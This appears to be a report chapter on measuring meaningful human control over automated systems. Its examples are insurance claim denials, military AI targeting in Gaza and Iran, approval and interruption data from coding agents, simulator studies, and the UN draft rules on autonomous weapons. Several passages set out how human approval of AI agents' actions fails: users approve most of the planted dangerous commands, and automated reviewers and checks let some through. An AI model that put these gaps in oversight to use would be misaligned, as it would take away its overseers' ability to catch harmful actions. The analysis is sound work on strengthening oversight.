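The counts also depend on what the software records as one approval. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users of its coding agent can approve a single action or all actions of that type for the session. Someone who allows 40 file changes may therefore leave 40 approvals on record, or one. Sometimes no person approves anything. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 43% to 92% of the code changes agents propose end up in the project, depending on the agent. It warns that a high share of accepted changes with few independent reviews means that the agent accepted its own work.

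### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in all. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, which a former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

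Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the spreadsheet that listed each doctor's cases. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team designed the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

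An average of 1.2 seconds limits how many claims can have had a careful review. The share of cases that took at least *t* seconds can't exceed 1.2/*t*, because those cases alone would otherwise push the average higher. So at most 2% of the flagged claims can have had a full minute, and at most one in 200 can have had four minutes. Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes per case for another kind of review, of requests to approve treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica report that the doctors' group PNHP republished. Some of Cigna's doctors complained that they couldn't do a good job in that time.

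If the figure is right, the doctors did not examine most of the claims they denied. Someone at Cigna may still have been in control, since Muney's team had chosen what went on the list and the denials may have followed the company's reasons closely. But regulators expected a doctor to look at the patient's records and use medical judgement, which could not be done in that time. One of the denials was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency that an outside doctor later found medically necessary.

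### Twenty seconds per target

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. It drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such systems. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male, and said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

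This figure is weaker evidence than Cigna's because it is one anonymous person's account of their own habit rather than an average from a log. The Israeli military also disputes the broader account. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the military's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The military describes the system as a tool for managing intelligence, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools serve a policy of mass killing.

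If analysts had already examined the intelligence on a target, the 20-second review could have been the last of several checks. But a rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show that they did. The source's description of what the reviewer checked also seems more informative than the time it took. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that someone is male, but even an hour spent on that question would not show whether he was a fighter.

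### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran in 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and that suggested and ranked targets for this campaign. The average interval between targets struck was less than 87 seconds. This doesn't measure how much human attention each target got, because a review can take longer than the interval between strikes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. That interval is about three times as long, but it isn't good evidence that reviewers became more careful after the first day.

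The time for a review is

average time per review = total time that reviewers spent / (number of targets × reviews per target)

and the public reports supply only the number of targets. The other quantities could vary enormously. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. If the reviewers of 1,000 targets all worked one 12-hour shift, the results would be:

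| Who reviews the targets | Average time |
|---|---|
| One commander, who approves every target | 43 seconds |
| 20 people, who divide the targets among them | 14 minutes |
| The same 20, if each target needs four separate reviews | 3.6 minutes per review |
| 2,000 people, who divide the targets among them | 24 hours of staff time |

The reviews may also have taken place before that day. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites the Israeli military's statement that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war. Planners added hundreds more sites in the final weeks. Legal advisers review American targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them, but three people familiar with the process told the newspaper that older targets may not have received fresh vetting. The hours spent studying a building could therefore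 all date from years before the war.

Officials and critics have both drawn firmer conclusions than the strike count supports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, as saying "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may be true, but a person can make a final decision in one second. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that meaningful human control is becoming harder to ensure. He may also be right, but he gave no figure. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made the more modest point that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

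On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. The building had once belonged to a naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an analyst noted the changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. More time with the same file would probably have led to the same decision. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

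### What people do with coding agents

AI agents that write and run software produce these counts in far greater numbers. Many ask for permission before they act, and the user can also stop them midway. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

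Anthropic's explanation is that people start by checking each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, and with experience let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an agent that doesn't stop to ask may also work longer per turn, which leaves more time to interrupt it. If experienced users' turns were 1.8 times as long as beginners', they would have interrupted no more often per minute. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which users interrupt more. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a default setting they didn't like.

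Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Either the agent needed less correction or the staff were checking its work less carefully. The agent's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the first explanation.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which provides data from outside the company, found that users interrupted in 3.5–5.2% of turns, but objected or asked for corrections after about 46% of prompts, once the agent had finished. Counting only interruptions would miss most of these objections. The 46% rate was about the same whether people wrote code alongside the agent or left all of it to the agent. But users can object this often and still miss security flaws. Code that agents wrote alone introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, against 0.15 for joint work.

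Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second AI agent that reviews the actions of OpenAI's coding agent in place of the user. It approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, by OpenAI's figures, and few people would take that rate alone as proof that it doesn't check them.

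A planted error distinguishes between the two explanations. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm, and in each session one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the testers also refused 3% of harmless requests, which is the refusal rate in ordinary use, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, compared with 2.9 for the better reviewer in the benefits office.

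The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that people get tired of confirming things, but notes that the check let the other 11% through.

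### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A user who turns off approvals and interrupts instead moves from being in the loop to being on the loop, and gives up the chance to stop an action before it happens. That matters little if she can undo the action, and Anthropic used its own model to estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For those few, an interruption comes too late. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, sensibly recommends letting low-risk actions go ahead, requiring approval for risky ones and prohibiting certain others.

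Someone who has already answered 50 requests notices very little, and might notice more by following the work as a whole. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that they engage more with a description of the whole job, unless the plans are just worse than the requests.

But nothing guarantees that she watches. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a permission request doesn't guarantee understanding either. It also cites interviews in which developers described four forms of oversight: limits set in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards. A developer who sets tight limits and later reads every line may have a great deal of control, yet record no approvals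 or interruptions, just like a developer who starts the agent and leaves it unattended.

So the shift changes the kind of control people have if they watch or review, and reduces their control if they do neither. We can't tell from usage data how many people are in each group. Anthropic's experiment tested only approvals. A fair comparison would also require planting harmful steps in sessions where users watch and interrupt, and counting how many they stop in time.

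### What a count can rule out

Some of these counts can rule out human control, but none can prove it. Suppose nobody can read a benefits file and form a view of it in less than two minutes. A caseworker who had only 20 seconds cannot have examined the file, so she lacked the kind of control that depends on examining it. If she had ten minutes, she may have examined it, but the time alone doesn't show that she did.

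The two-minute threshold needs a basis. An office could give its best caseworkers archived files with planted errors, shorten the time step by step, and see when they start to miss nearly all the errors. The log also has to capture all the time that staff spend on a review. If they read the file in another program before they open the decision screen, 20 seconds on that screen doesn't show how long the review took.

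Override rates allow a similar argument when somebody has independently estimated how often the software is wrong:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and staff override 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. If they override 6%, they could be catching anywhere from none of the errors to all of them.

The number of interruptions matters less than the time available to interrupt. If an agent sends an email half a second after announcing it, nobody watching can stop it, and an inspector can establish this without waiting for an incident. A commander can likewise have too little time to examine what she approves. According to a 2024 CSET report cited by the defence news site C4ISRNET, Maven's ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander who made each decision personally would have 3.6 seconds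 for each. Dividing the hour this way is legitimate here because only one person is deciding. Staff could prepare the decisions for her, but then they would be doing any real examination, and an inspector would have to test them.

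## Feeling in control and being in control

Logs of approvals and interruptions don't record whether people felt in charge, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried several measures of human control on a simulated medical task. They found that questionnaires were easy to administer, while judging people's decisions required an expert.

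Feelings may also affect what people do. Psychologists call the experience of starting and controlling an action the *sense of agency*. It tends to weaken as automation increases, according to research cited in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, and people who feel they didn't cause something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. A caseworker who feels the software made the decision may see no reason to check it or answer for it.

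The sense of agency can also distort perception. In *intentional binding*, the time between an action and its effect seems shorter than it was. In *sensory attenuation*, people perceive their own actions as weaker than they were. Researchers could use these effects to measure the sense of agency without a questionnaire, for instance by asking how long after a button press a tone sounded. But this would still measure a feeling, and people can feel in control of things they can't influence.

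### Steering around a motorcyclist

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compares drivers' feelings with their behaviour. Twenty-four drivers sat in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road, and drivers could steer but not brake. To overtake slower traffic, they had to move into the oncoming lane.

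Each driver completed one manual run and eight automated runs, each lasting under two minutes. In four of the automated runs, the driver and the automation pushed on the wheel at the same time. In the other four, they took turns. The automation let go when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually took over again once she had gone more than a second without pushing.

The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance. In every automated run, this path led into a motorcyclist. The car gave no warning and would crash unless the driver acted. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might make such mistakes and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

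After each automated run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on the four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: the driver had sufficient control, the car understood her intentions, she understood the car, they were working towards the same goal, and she felt responsible. The other two were about safety and trust. The researchers did not ask about the moral operational design domain because it was the same in both modes.

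They then predicted 15 links between these ratings and the vehicle's data, but only one held. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less she felt that the car understood her (β = −0.34, p = 0.001). β is the slope of the relationship, and p is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if none existed. Fifteen tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 0.75 false positives on average if there were no real links, so a cautious reader might require p to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which this result satisfies.

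Drivers also felt *more* in control in runs where they reacted more slowly to the failure (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). This link is significant but doesn't pass the stricter threshold, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it is a problem for using the ratings as a measure of control, since a driver who responds more slowly to an emergency would normally be considered to have less control.

One possible explanation is that drivers who feel in control relax and react late. The researchers doubt this, because drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster when they shared the steering. However, their analysis of the ratings accounted for the difference between the modes, so within each mode, drivers may still have relaxed and reacted late in the runs where they felt most in control. The researchers suggest instead that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes drivers feel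 more in control.

### Comparing the two ways of steering

The researchers also made eight predictions about how behaviour would differ between the two modes, and four of them held.

| Measure | Predicted for shared steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | Shorter |
| Greatest force the driver used | Lower | Lower |
| Shortest time to a collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Longer |
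| Takeovers by the driver | More | More |
| Pushing against each other | Less | No clear difference |
| Steering reversals | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Less | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the automation's path | More | No clear difference |

Drivers also rated shared steering higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers had made no predictions about these ratings and treat the differences as exploratory. Still, feelings and behaviour mostly favour the same design, even though they hardly match run by run. That might be good enough for a manufacturer choosing between two designs, but not for an accident investigator, who needs to know about one run.

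The agreement may be partly an artefact, because some of the gap in takeovers and reaction times could come from how the researchers defined them. With shared steering, they counted a takeover when the driver began to push against the automation, but with turn-taking they counted one only when she pushed hard enough to disengage it. They also identified the start of a reaction differently in the two modes.

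The study had only 24 drivers. All were between 23 and 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, and most had little experience of automated cars. With so few people, the study could easily have missed real links between ratings and behaviour. The researchers therefore present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers.

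At the end, drivers described in their own words when they had and hadn't felt in control. Two researchers judged which of 57 factors, such as a wheel that resisted the driver, appeared in the answers. They agreed on 38 of them, or 67%. If they had marked factors at random, at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 72%. That comparison understates their agreement because the list included no factor that both had rejected. On a statistic designed for such cases, their agreement was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. After discussing their differences, they settled on 47 factors. These are a good source of ideas about why drivers felt as they did, but they don't show how common each reason is.

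### A car that understood nothing

The study's only confirmed link between behaviour and ratings is also its most troubling result. Drivers could feel understood by the car, but its controller had fixed settings, followed a recorded path and, in the researchers' words, "never truly 'understands' the driver". If a driver had changed her mind about when to overtake, the automation would still have aimed for the same path. It would therefore fail a tracking test that checked whether its behaviour changed when her intentions did.

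The researchers infer that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning the controller, without making it more responsive to the driver's intentions. A manufacturer that wanted a better score could make the wheel lighter. This might be a real improvement, since a car that is easy to overrule gives the driver more control. But conflict between the driver and the automation also stops when the driver gives in. In this simulator, a driver who never resisted would have hit the motorcyclist without producing any conflict.

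Drivers rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes, with no significant difference between them. The researchers had told drivers that they remained fully responsible for the car, and concluded that this was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system's limits may have left them less able to act on that responsibility. A high rating may only show that someone has listened to the instructions. An employer could use the same method to persuade an operator to act as a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures the operator had little control over.

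Ratings of responsibility can still depend on what people are able to do. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants chose among the actions open to a human overseer. The number of available actions affected how much moral responsibility they assigned to the overseer and the system, but not to the system's developer. It also affected the accuracy and speed of their decisions. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, people's feelings of responsibility likewise followed their measured share in the outcome.

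### Deciding who gets a hospital bed

Two Dutch studies used versions of the same simulation, in which a pandemic has filled the hospitals and someone must send each patient to intensive care, to a ward or home. Both compared three ways of working with software, which could advise a person who made every decision, split the patients with that person, or decide every case using rules based partly on values the person had stated beforehand.

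In the smaller study, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven health professionals thought aloud while they worked and then gave interviews. In the larger one, by Van den Bosch and colleagues, 21 participants without medical training rated how much control they had, and the researchers counted how many decisions followed the ethical guidelines for the task.

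| Who decides | Control the professionals felt | Control the lay participants reported | Lay participants' decisions that followed the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | — | No significant difference between the four | Fewest |
| The person, with advice | High | | More |
| The person and the software, on different patients | Some | | Most |
| The software, by rules set beforehand | None | | About as few as for the person alone |

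The professionals' sense of control is questionable at both extremes. They felt most in control when the software only advised them. Yet many said they took advice that differed from their own opinion as a sign to change their decision. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice was based on the answers of ten people who were not experts. The professionals made every decision, but the software influenced them more than their sense of complete control suggests.

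When the software decided every case, the professionals felt no control, even if they thought it was following their values. Yet they had influenced its decisions. Before the task, they could state a priority on each of four characteristics, such as age or having children, and the software added or subtracted 0.25 points for each. For someone who had stated all four, a patient with average symptoms would normally go to the ward, but would qualify for intensive care if she matched at least three priorities and go home if she matched none. The researchers suspect that control feels weaker when its effects are delayed.

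On a five-point scale, average felt responsibility was 4.58 when the software advised and 4.16 when it shared the patients. With only six or seven people, two or three of them answering one point lower would produce roughly this difference. Everyone also went through the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the answers. However, the interviews are consistent with the lower score, since the professionals said they did not feel responsible for the software's decisions.

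Among the lay participants, the design changed how well decisions followed the guidelines, but the study found no significant difference in how much control people said they had. With about 20 people, that doesn't show that the designs felt the same. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that their subjective measures are sensitive enough to distinguish the designs, but the differences they found were in how engaging, believable and morally burdensome the task seemed.

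The researchers also doubt their question about whether participants' decisions had led to a good distribution of care. Someone could answer yes because the software had distributed care well, while feeling no control over the software.

Their behavioural measures had faults too. A nurse with over 20 years' ambulance experience had judged in advance which decisions complied with the guidelines, considering each patient separately and without knowing how many beds were free. Some participants seem to have sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward to save an intensive care bed for somebody worse off. This counted as a violation, although it may have shown unusually good control of the whole situation.

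Another measure compared decisions with participants' stated moral values, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was close to zero in every design, and was −0.14 even when the software decided by rules that included those values. Symptoms and the shortage of beds also shaped these decisions, but a measure that can't detect values written into the rules is unlikely to detect them in a person's judgement. The researchers attribute this to their method of asking about values, which they think was too abstract to make people reflect.

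### Asking operators why they missed something

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) suggest combining feelings of control with other evidence. They consider a robot that searches a burning building, makes routine decisions itself and hands morally sensitive ones to an operator. The robot may wrongly treat a sensitive decision, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim, as routine. It counts as a hit if the operator then takes over the decision and a miss if she doesn't.

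Five experts on human control responded to six deliberately provocative statements about measurement. They thought that good results were at most indirect evidence of control, since a person in full control can make a mistake. They considered the hit rate important but cared much less about needless interventions, because an operator who takes back a routine decision still keeps responsibility for it. That is reasonable for measuring control, but, as with planted errors, an operator who took back every decision would score perfectly on hit rate alone.

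The experts also wanted to know why an operator missed something. If the robot's messages had overwhelmed her, the experts thought she lacked meaningful control, even if she had the authority to intervene. If she hadn't recognised the moral problem because she was inexperienced, they thought her control was low but that training might improve it. The hit rate would be the same in both cases.

Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose four kinds of evidence:

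- a rating of how much control the operator felt;
- questions about the robot and the fire, asked during random pauses in a simulation, to test whether she knows what is going on;
- her hit rate over several simulations;
- an interview afterwards about the reasons for her misses.

The pauses avoid relying on the operator's memory, but they interrupt the work the researchers want to observe. The interview seems a better use of self-report than a rating, because it asks her to help explain a failure the researchers have already observed rather than to certify that she had control. The researchers can also check her account against the messages on her screen.

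In a later experiment, described in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people supervise simulated firefighting robots. Each person worked with one robot that made more decisions itself and one that made fewer. As the researchers had predicted, meaningful human control was higher with the less autonomous robot. People also trusted that robot's morality more.

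The robots explained how they allocated decisions in one of three ways. Some gave no extra information, some named the features that had influenced them, and some described the possible consequences of each choice. People who read about the consequences disagreed with the robot more and took back more decisions, especially when the moral stakes were higher. A questionnaire about feelings could have missed this change in behavior, but the change doesn't show that people were right to take those decisions back.

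### Two explanations for a mismatch

When ratings and behaviour disagree, one of the measures may be faulty. A driver who gives one rating for a whole run has to combine a few seconds of emergency with a minute and a half of ordinary driving. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* therefore recommends looking at how feelings change during a run. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that people who rate an experience afterwards may not remember it vividly, and propose having them repeat the decision and talk it through in an open interview.

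The other possibility is that both instruments work and measure different things. An experiment could help to distinguish these explanations by changing how control feels separately from how much of it people have. Researchers could make the wheel light or heavy and, independently, limit how far the car can turn, so that in half the runs nobody could steer around an obstacle. They should ask for ratings after runs in which nothing goes wrong, since a driver who has just hit a motorcyclist knows that she lacked control. With invented figures, the average ratings of "sufficient control" might be:

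| | The car could avoid an obstacle | The car could not |
|---|---|---|
| Light wheel | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Heavy wheel | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Here, changing the weight of the wheel changes the rating by 2.8 points, while changing the driver's real ability to avoid a crash changes it by 0.2. The question would be a good measure of how the steering feels but nearly useless for measuring what the driver can do. If neither change affected the ratings, the question would probably be a bad measure of both.

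How much a mismatch between feeling in control and being in control matters depends on the component of control. People's ability to intervene doesn't depend on their opinion of it, so their ratings are only a proxy, and a test with simulated failures should take precedence. Awareness of responsibility, however, is partly a state of mind, so researchers can't establish it from steering data alone. Asking people is a fairly direct way to find out, provided they aren't just repeating their instructions.

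Researchers also disagree about whether control has to be felt. Van der Waa and colleagues count the experience of control as one of three dimensions of meaningful human control, alongside compliance with ethical guidelines and with people's moral values. On that view, the health professionals lacked one dimension of control when the software decided by rules they had helped to set. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires only that the system respond to the right reasons, so a legislature can have control over a car without feeling in control when it brakes. The second view seems more plausible for distant designers and lawmakers. For a person who is supposed to step in, not feeling in control is a practical problem, because she may not try to intervene.

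The two kinds of mismatch need different remedies. If a driver feels in control but can't avoid a crash, the manufacturer should change the car or stop relying on her to prevent one, and reassuring her would make things worse. If people have influence but don't feel it, as the health professionals did, showing them the effects of their influence may help. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating what the software would do with a person's instructions before the person gives them. A doctor could then change her answer about age and see which patients would lose their beds.

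## Countable limits in the draft rules on autonomous weapons

Diplomats who want to regulate autonomous weapons have mostly tried to restrict where, when and against what a military may use them. An inspector could check many of these limits without assessing the operator, whereas simulations and questionnaires assess the people who are supposed to have control.

The most developed text comes from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Under the group's draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), people need to exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft does not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

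### What an inspector could check

The draft lists five measures states should take to ensure such judgement and control. Each has a part that an inspector could count, time or look up, and a part that somebody has to judge.

| Measure in the draft | What an inspector can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command | Who gave the order, and whether a person recorded a legal assessment | Whether the assessment was sound and took due account of "ethical considerations" |
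| Effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control | Duration, area, number of engagements, list of permitted target types | Whether they could "adequately" anticipate the effects |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Changes in the log that no person approved | Which changes are significant |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Seconds between the command and the weapon's shutdown | How fast is fast enough |
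| A defined perimeter, and military objects only | Whether the weapon stayed inside the boundary | Whether an object was military at that moment |

The draft rules set no numbers even for the limits that can be counted. Each state would choose its own values, so two hours and two years would both count as limits on duration. The draft also joins the options in its deactivation measure with "and/or", so a weapon that destroys itself after a day could satisfy the measure even if nobody can call it off before then.

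Limits of this kind suit people who think that control can be exercised in advance. In 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can exercise control indirectly beforehand. His questions appear in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks. An officer who restricts a weapon to one valley for two hours has exercised indirect control, even if she doesn't monitor it afterward.

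### How much a limit does

Imagine a weapon that hunts missile launchers and sometimes mistakes refrigerated lorries for them. If lorries turn up at a steady rate, then

expected wrong strikes = lorries per km² per hour × area × hours × share mistaken for launchers

With 0.1 lorries per km² per hour, an area of 25 km², a duration of two hours and a 2% error rate, there would be 0.1 wrong strikes per mission on average. Over 100 km² and eight hours, the average rises to 1.6. The risk depends on area multiplied by time, so 50 km² for one hour carries the same risk as 25 km² for two, and an inspector who checks only one of them learns little. A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage however wrong the other figures turn out to be.

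These limits therefore protect people whoever is in command. That is an advantage over measures such as approval rates, which may reflect nothing that matters to anyone on the ground. But somebody has to know two of the four figures in the formula, the number of lorries and the error rate, because nobody can set them as limits.

### A commander who doesn't understand her weapon

Suppose a commander launches this weapon with the tighter limits. It may attack only missile launchers, at most four of them, within 25 km² and two hours. It can't change its own parameters, and it shuts down five seconds after she tells it to. A legal adviser has approved the mission based on the 2% error rate given in the manual.

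The testers obtained that figure with lorries whose cooling units were switched off. When the units are running, the weapon mistakes half the lorries for launchers. The expected number of wrong strikes is then slightly under 2.5 because the weapon stops after four. The commander has had no training on the weapon and doesn't know about the problem. She could stop the attack at any time but sees no reason to.

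The mission meets every numerical limit, and the limits do some good, because without them the weapon might have destroyed a dozen lorries. Yet the commander is hardly directing what happens. Her attack is not acceptable under the draft as a whole, since she could not adequately anticipate its effects. Under a separate part, states should also ensure, through testing and training, that the people in charge understand what the weapon can and can't do. But a government reporting on its compliance would find it much easier to supply the numbers than evidence of her understanding.

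A second commander might let the same weapon operate over 60 km² for three hours, but she has studied its faults and launches it during a curfew that keeps lorries off the roads. She has more control despite her looser limits, so using the limits to rank the two missions by control would put them in the wrong order.

In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told the group that users' functional understanding is "a key component of meaningful human control" (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). An army could test that understanding much as an office plants errors, by showing the commander 20 recorded scenes, some with cooling units running, and asking what the weapon would attack.

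Suitable material is starting to appear. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) collects realistic situations in which militaries might use autonomous weapons for targeting. The UN's disarmament research institute used some of these scenarios in four workshops for delegates during the group's September session. The workshops dealt with legal compliance, but the same scenarios could also be used to test whether officers understand their weapons.

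### Five elements in a chain

Military lawyers and researchers have tried to connect the limits with the knowledge behind them. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, looked for common ground among earlier proposals, drawing on a literature by campaigners, governments, the Red Cross, lawyers and philosophers. The proposals often used different terms for related ideas. Restricting the context of an attack, understanding the weapon and understanding the environment, for instance, all make the result more predictable. Kwik reduced the proposals to five elements:

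- *awareness* of the weapon and the situation;
- *weaponeering*, a military term for choosing and configuring a weapon to suit the target;
- *context control*, which includes limits on where and when the weapon operates;
- *predictability* of the effects;
- *accountability* for them.

Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, which together make prediction possible, and accountability depends on all of these. The commander with the lorries has excellent context control, but it wasn't based on awareness, so her prediction fails. Accountability may then fail too, because a court might be unable to convict her of a serious violation if she had neither the knowledge nor the intent that the crime requires.

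Kwik describes three ways in which awareness can be missing, and methods from earlier sections can help detect each one. A quiz can reveal ignorance of the system, planted errors can reveal automation bias, and questions during random pauses in a simulation can reveal that somebody has lost track of the situation. This makes the framework more useful to an inspector than a list of limits alone. But the framework is built from what earlier authors agree on, and they may all have overlooked the same element. None of its five elements clearly covers the manipulated commander, who knows her weapon well but gets her beliefs about hostile cars from its rankings.

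British researchers and diplomats have widened the period in which to look for human control. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the government's defence laboratory Dstl, presented a paper on maintaining human control of AI-enabled systems at a NATO workshop in 2019. British diplomats have argued at the UN that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life, including during design and testing. The lorry example supports this view, because the testers could have prevented the mistake more easily than anyone in the field. The December draft also calls for human judgement and control "across the lifecycle". But counting more stages makes it easier to find some human control in any weapon, so an inspector would still need to check whether the testers' knowledge reached the commander.

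NATO researchers also made metrics a theme of a workshop on meaningful human control. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO propose simulations like their hospital-bed experiments. Asking the commander how much control she feels would mislead, because she feels in control until the first lorry burns. Checking her decisions against ethical guidelines could reveal the problem, provided the simulation includes lorries with their cooling on.

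### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but called the text "significantly watered down". Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on late changes that removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States also forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI.

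Some of these deletions matter little for measurement, since no inspector could have counted ethical considerations. Others removed things that were among the easiest to test. Engineers can express reliability as a failure rate, and an investigator can check whether a log links a strike to an order and whether a person reviewed the target. Human Rights Watch does not list limits on duration, area and engagements among the deletions, so they probably survived in some form.

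A smaller change affects the commander directly. The December draft said states should ensure that people *understand* a weapon's capabilities and limits. Introducing a new version on 3 September, In den Bosch explained that understanding "is difficult to ensure" and that the text would now ensure only that the capabilities and limits *can* be understood (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). He described the adopted report in similar terms the following week. An accurate manual that the commander never opened might therefore be enough. The British "opportunity" test for the intelligence services has the same flaw.

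The central phrase also seems to have changed. In den Bosch and the Turkish delegation both referred to "control and human judgment". Three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch had urged delegates in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) to link "human" to both nouns. In the new word order, a determined lawyer could argue that only the judgment has to be human.

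Counting also requires knowing what one weapon is. Earlier drafts defined an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other components, but the adopted definition requires only that the components be "operating together". The lawyer Aurel Sari objects in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it may change with the circumstances, so it is not always possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Suppose ten launchers share one targeting program, and each system may carry out four engagements. The limit is 40 engagements if each launcher is a system, but only four if the whole network is a single system.

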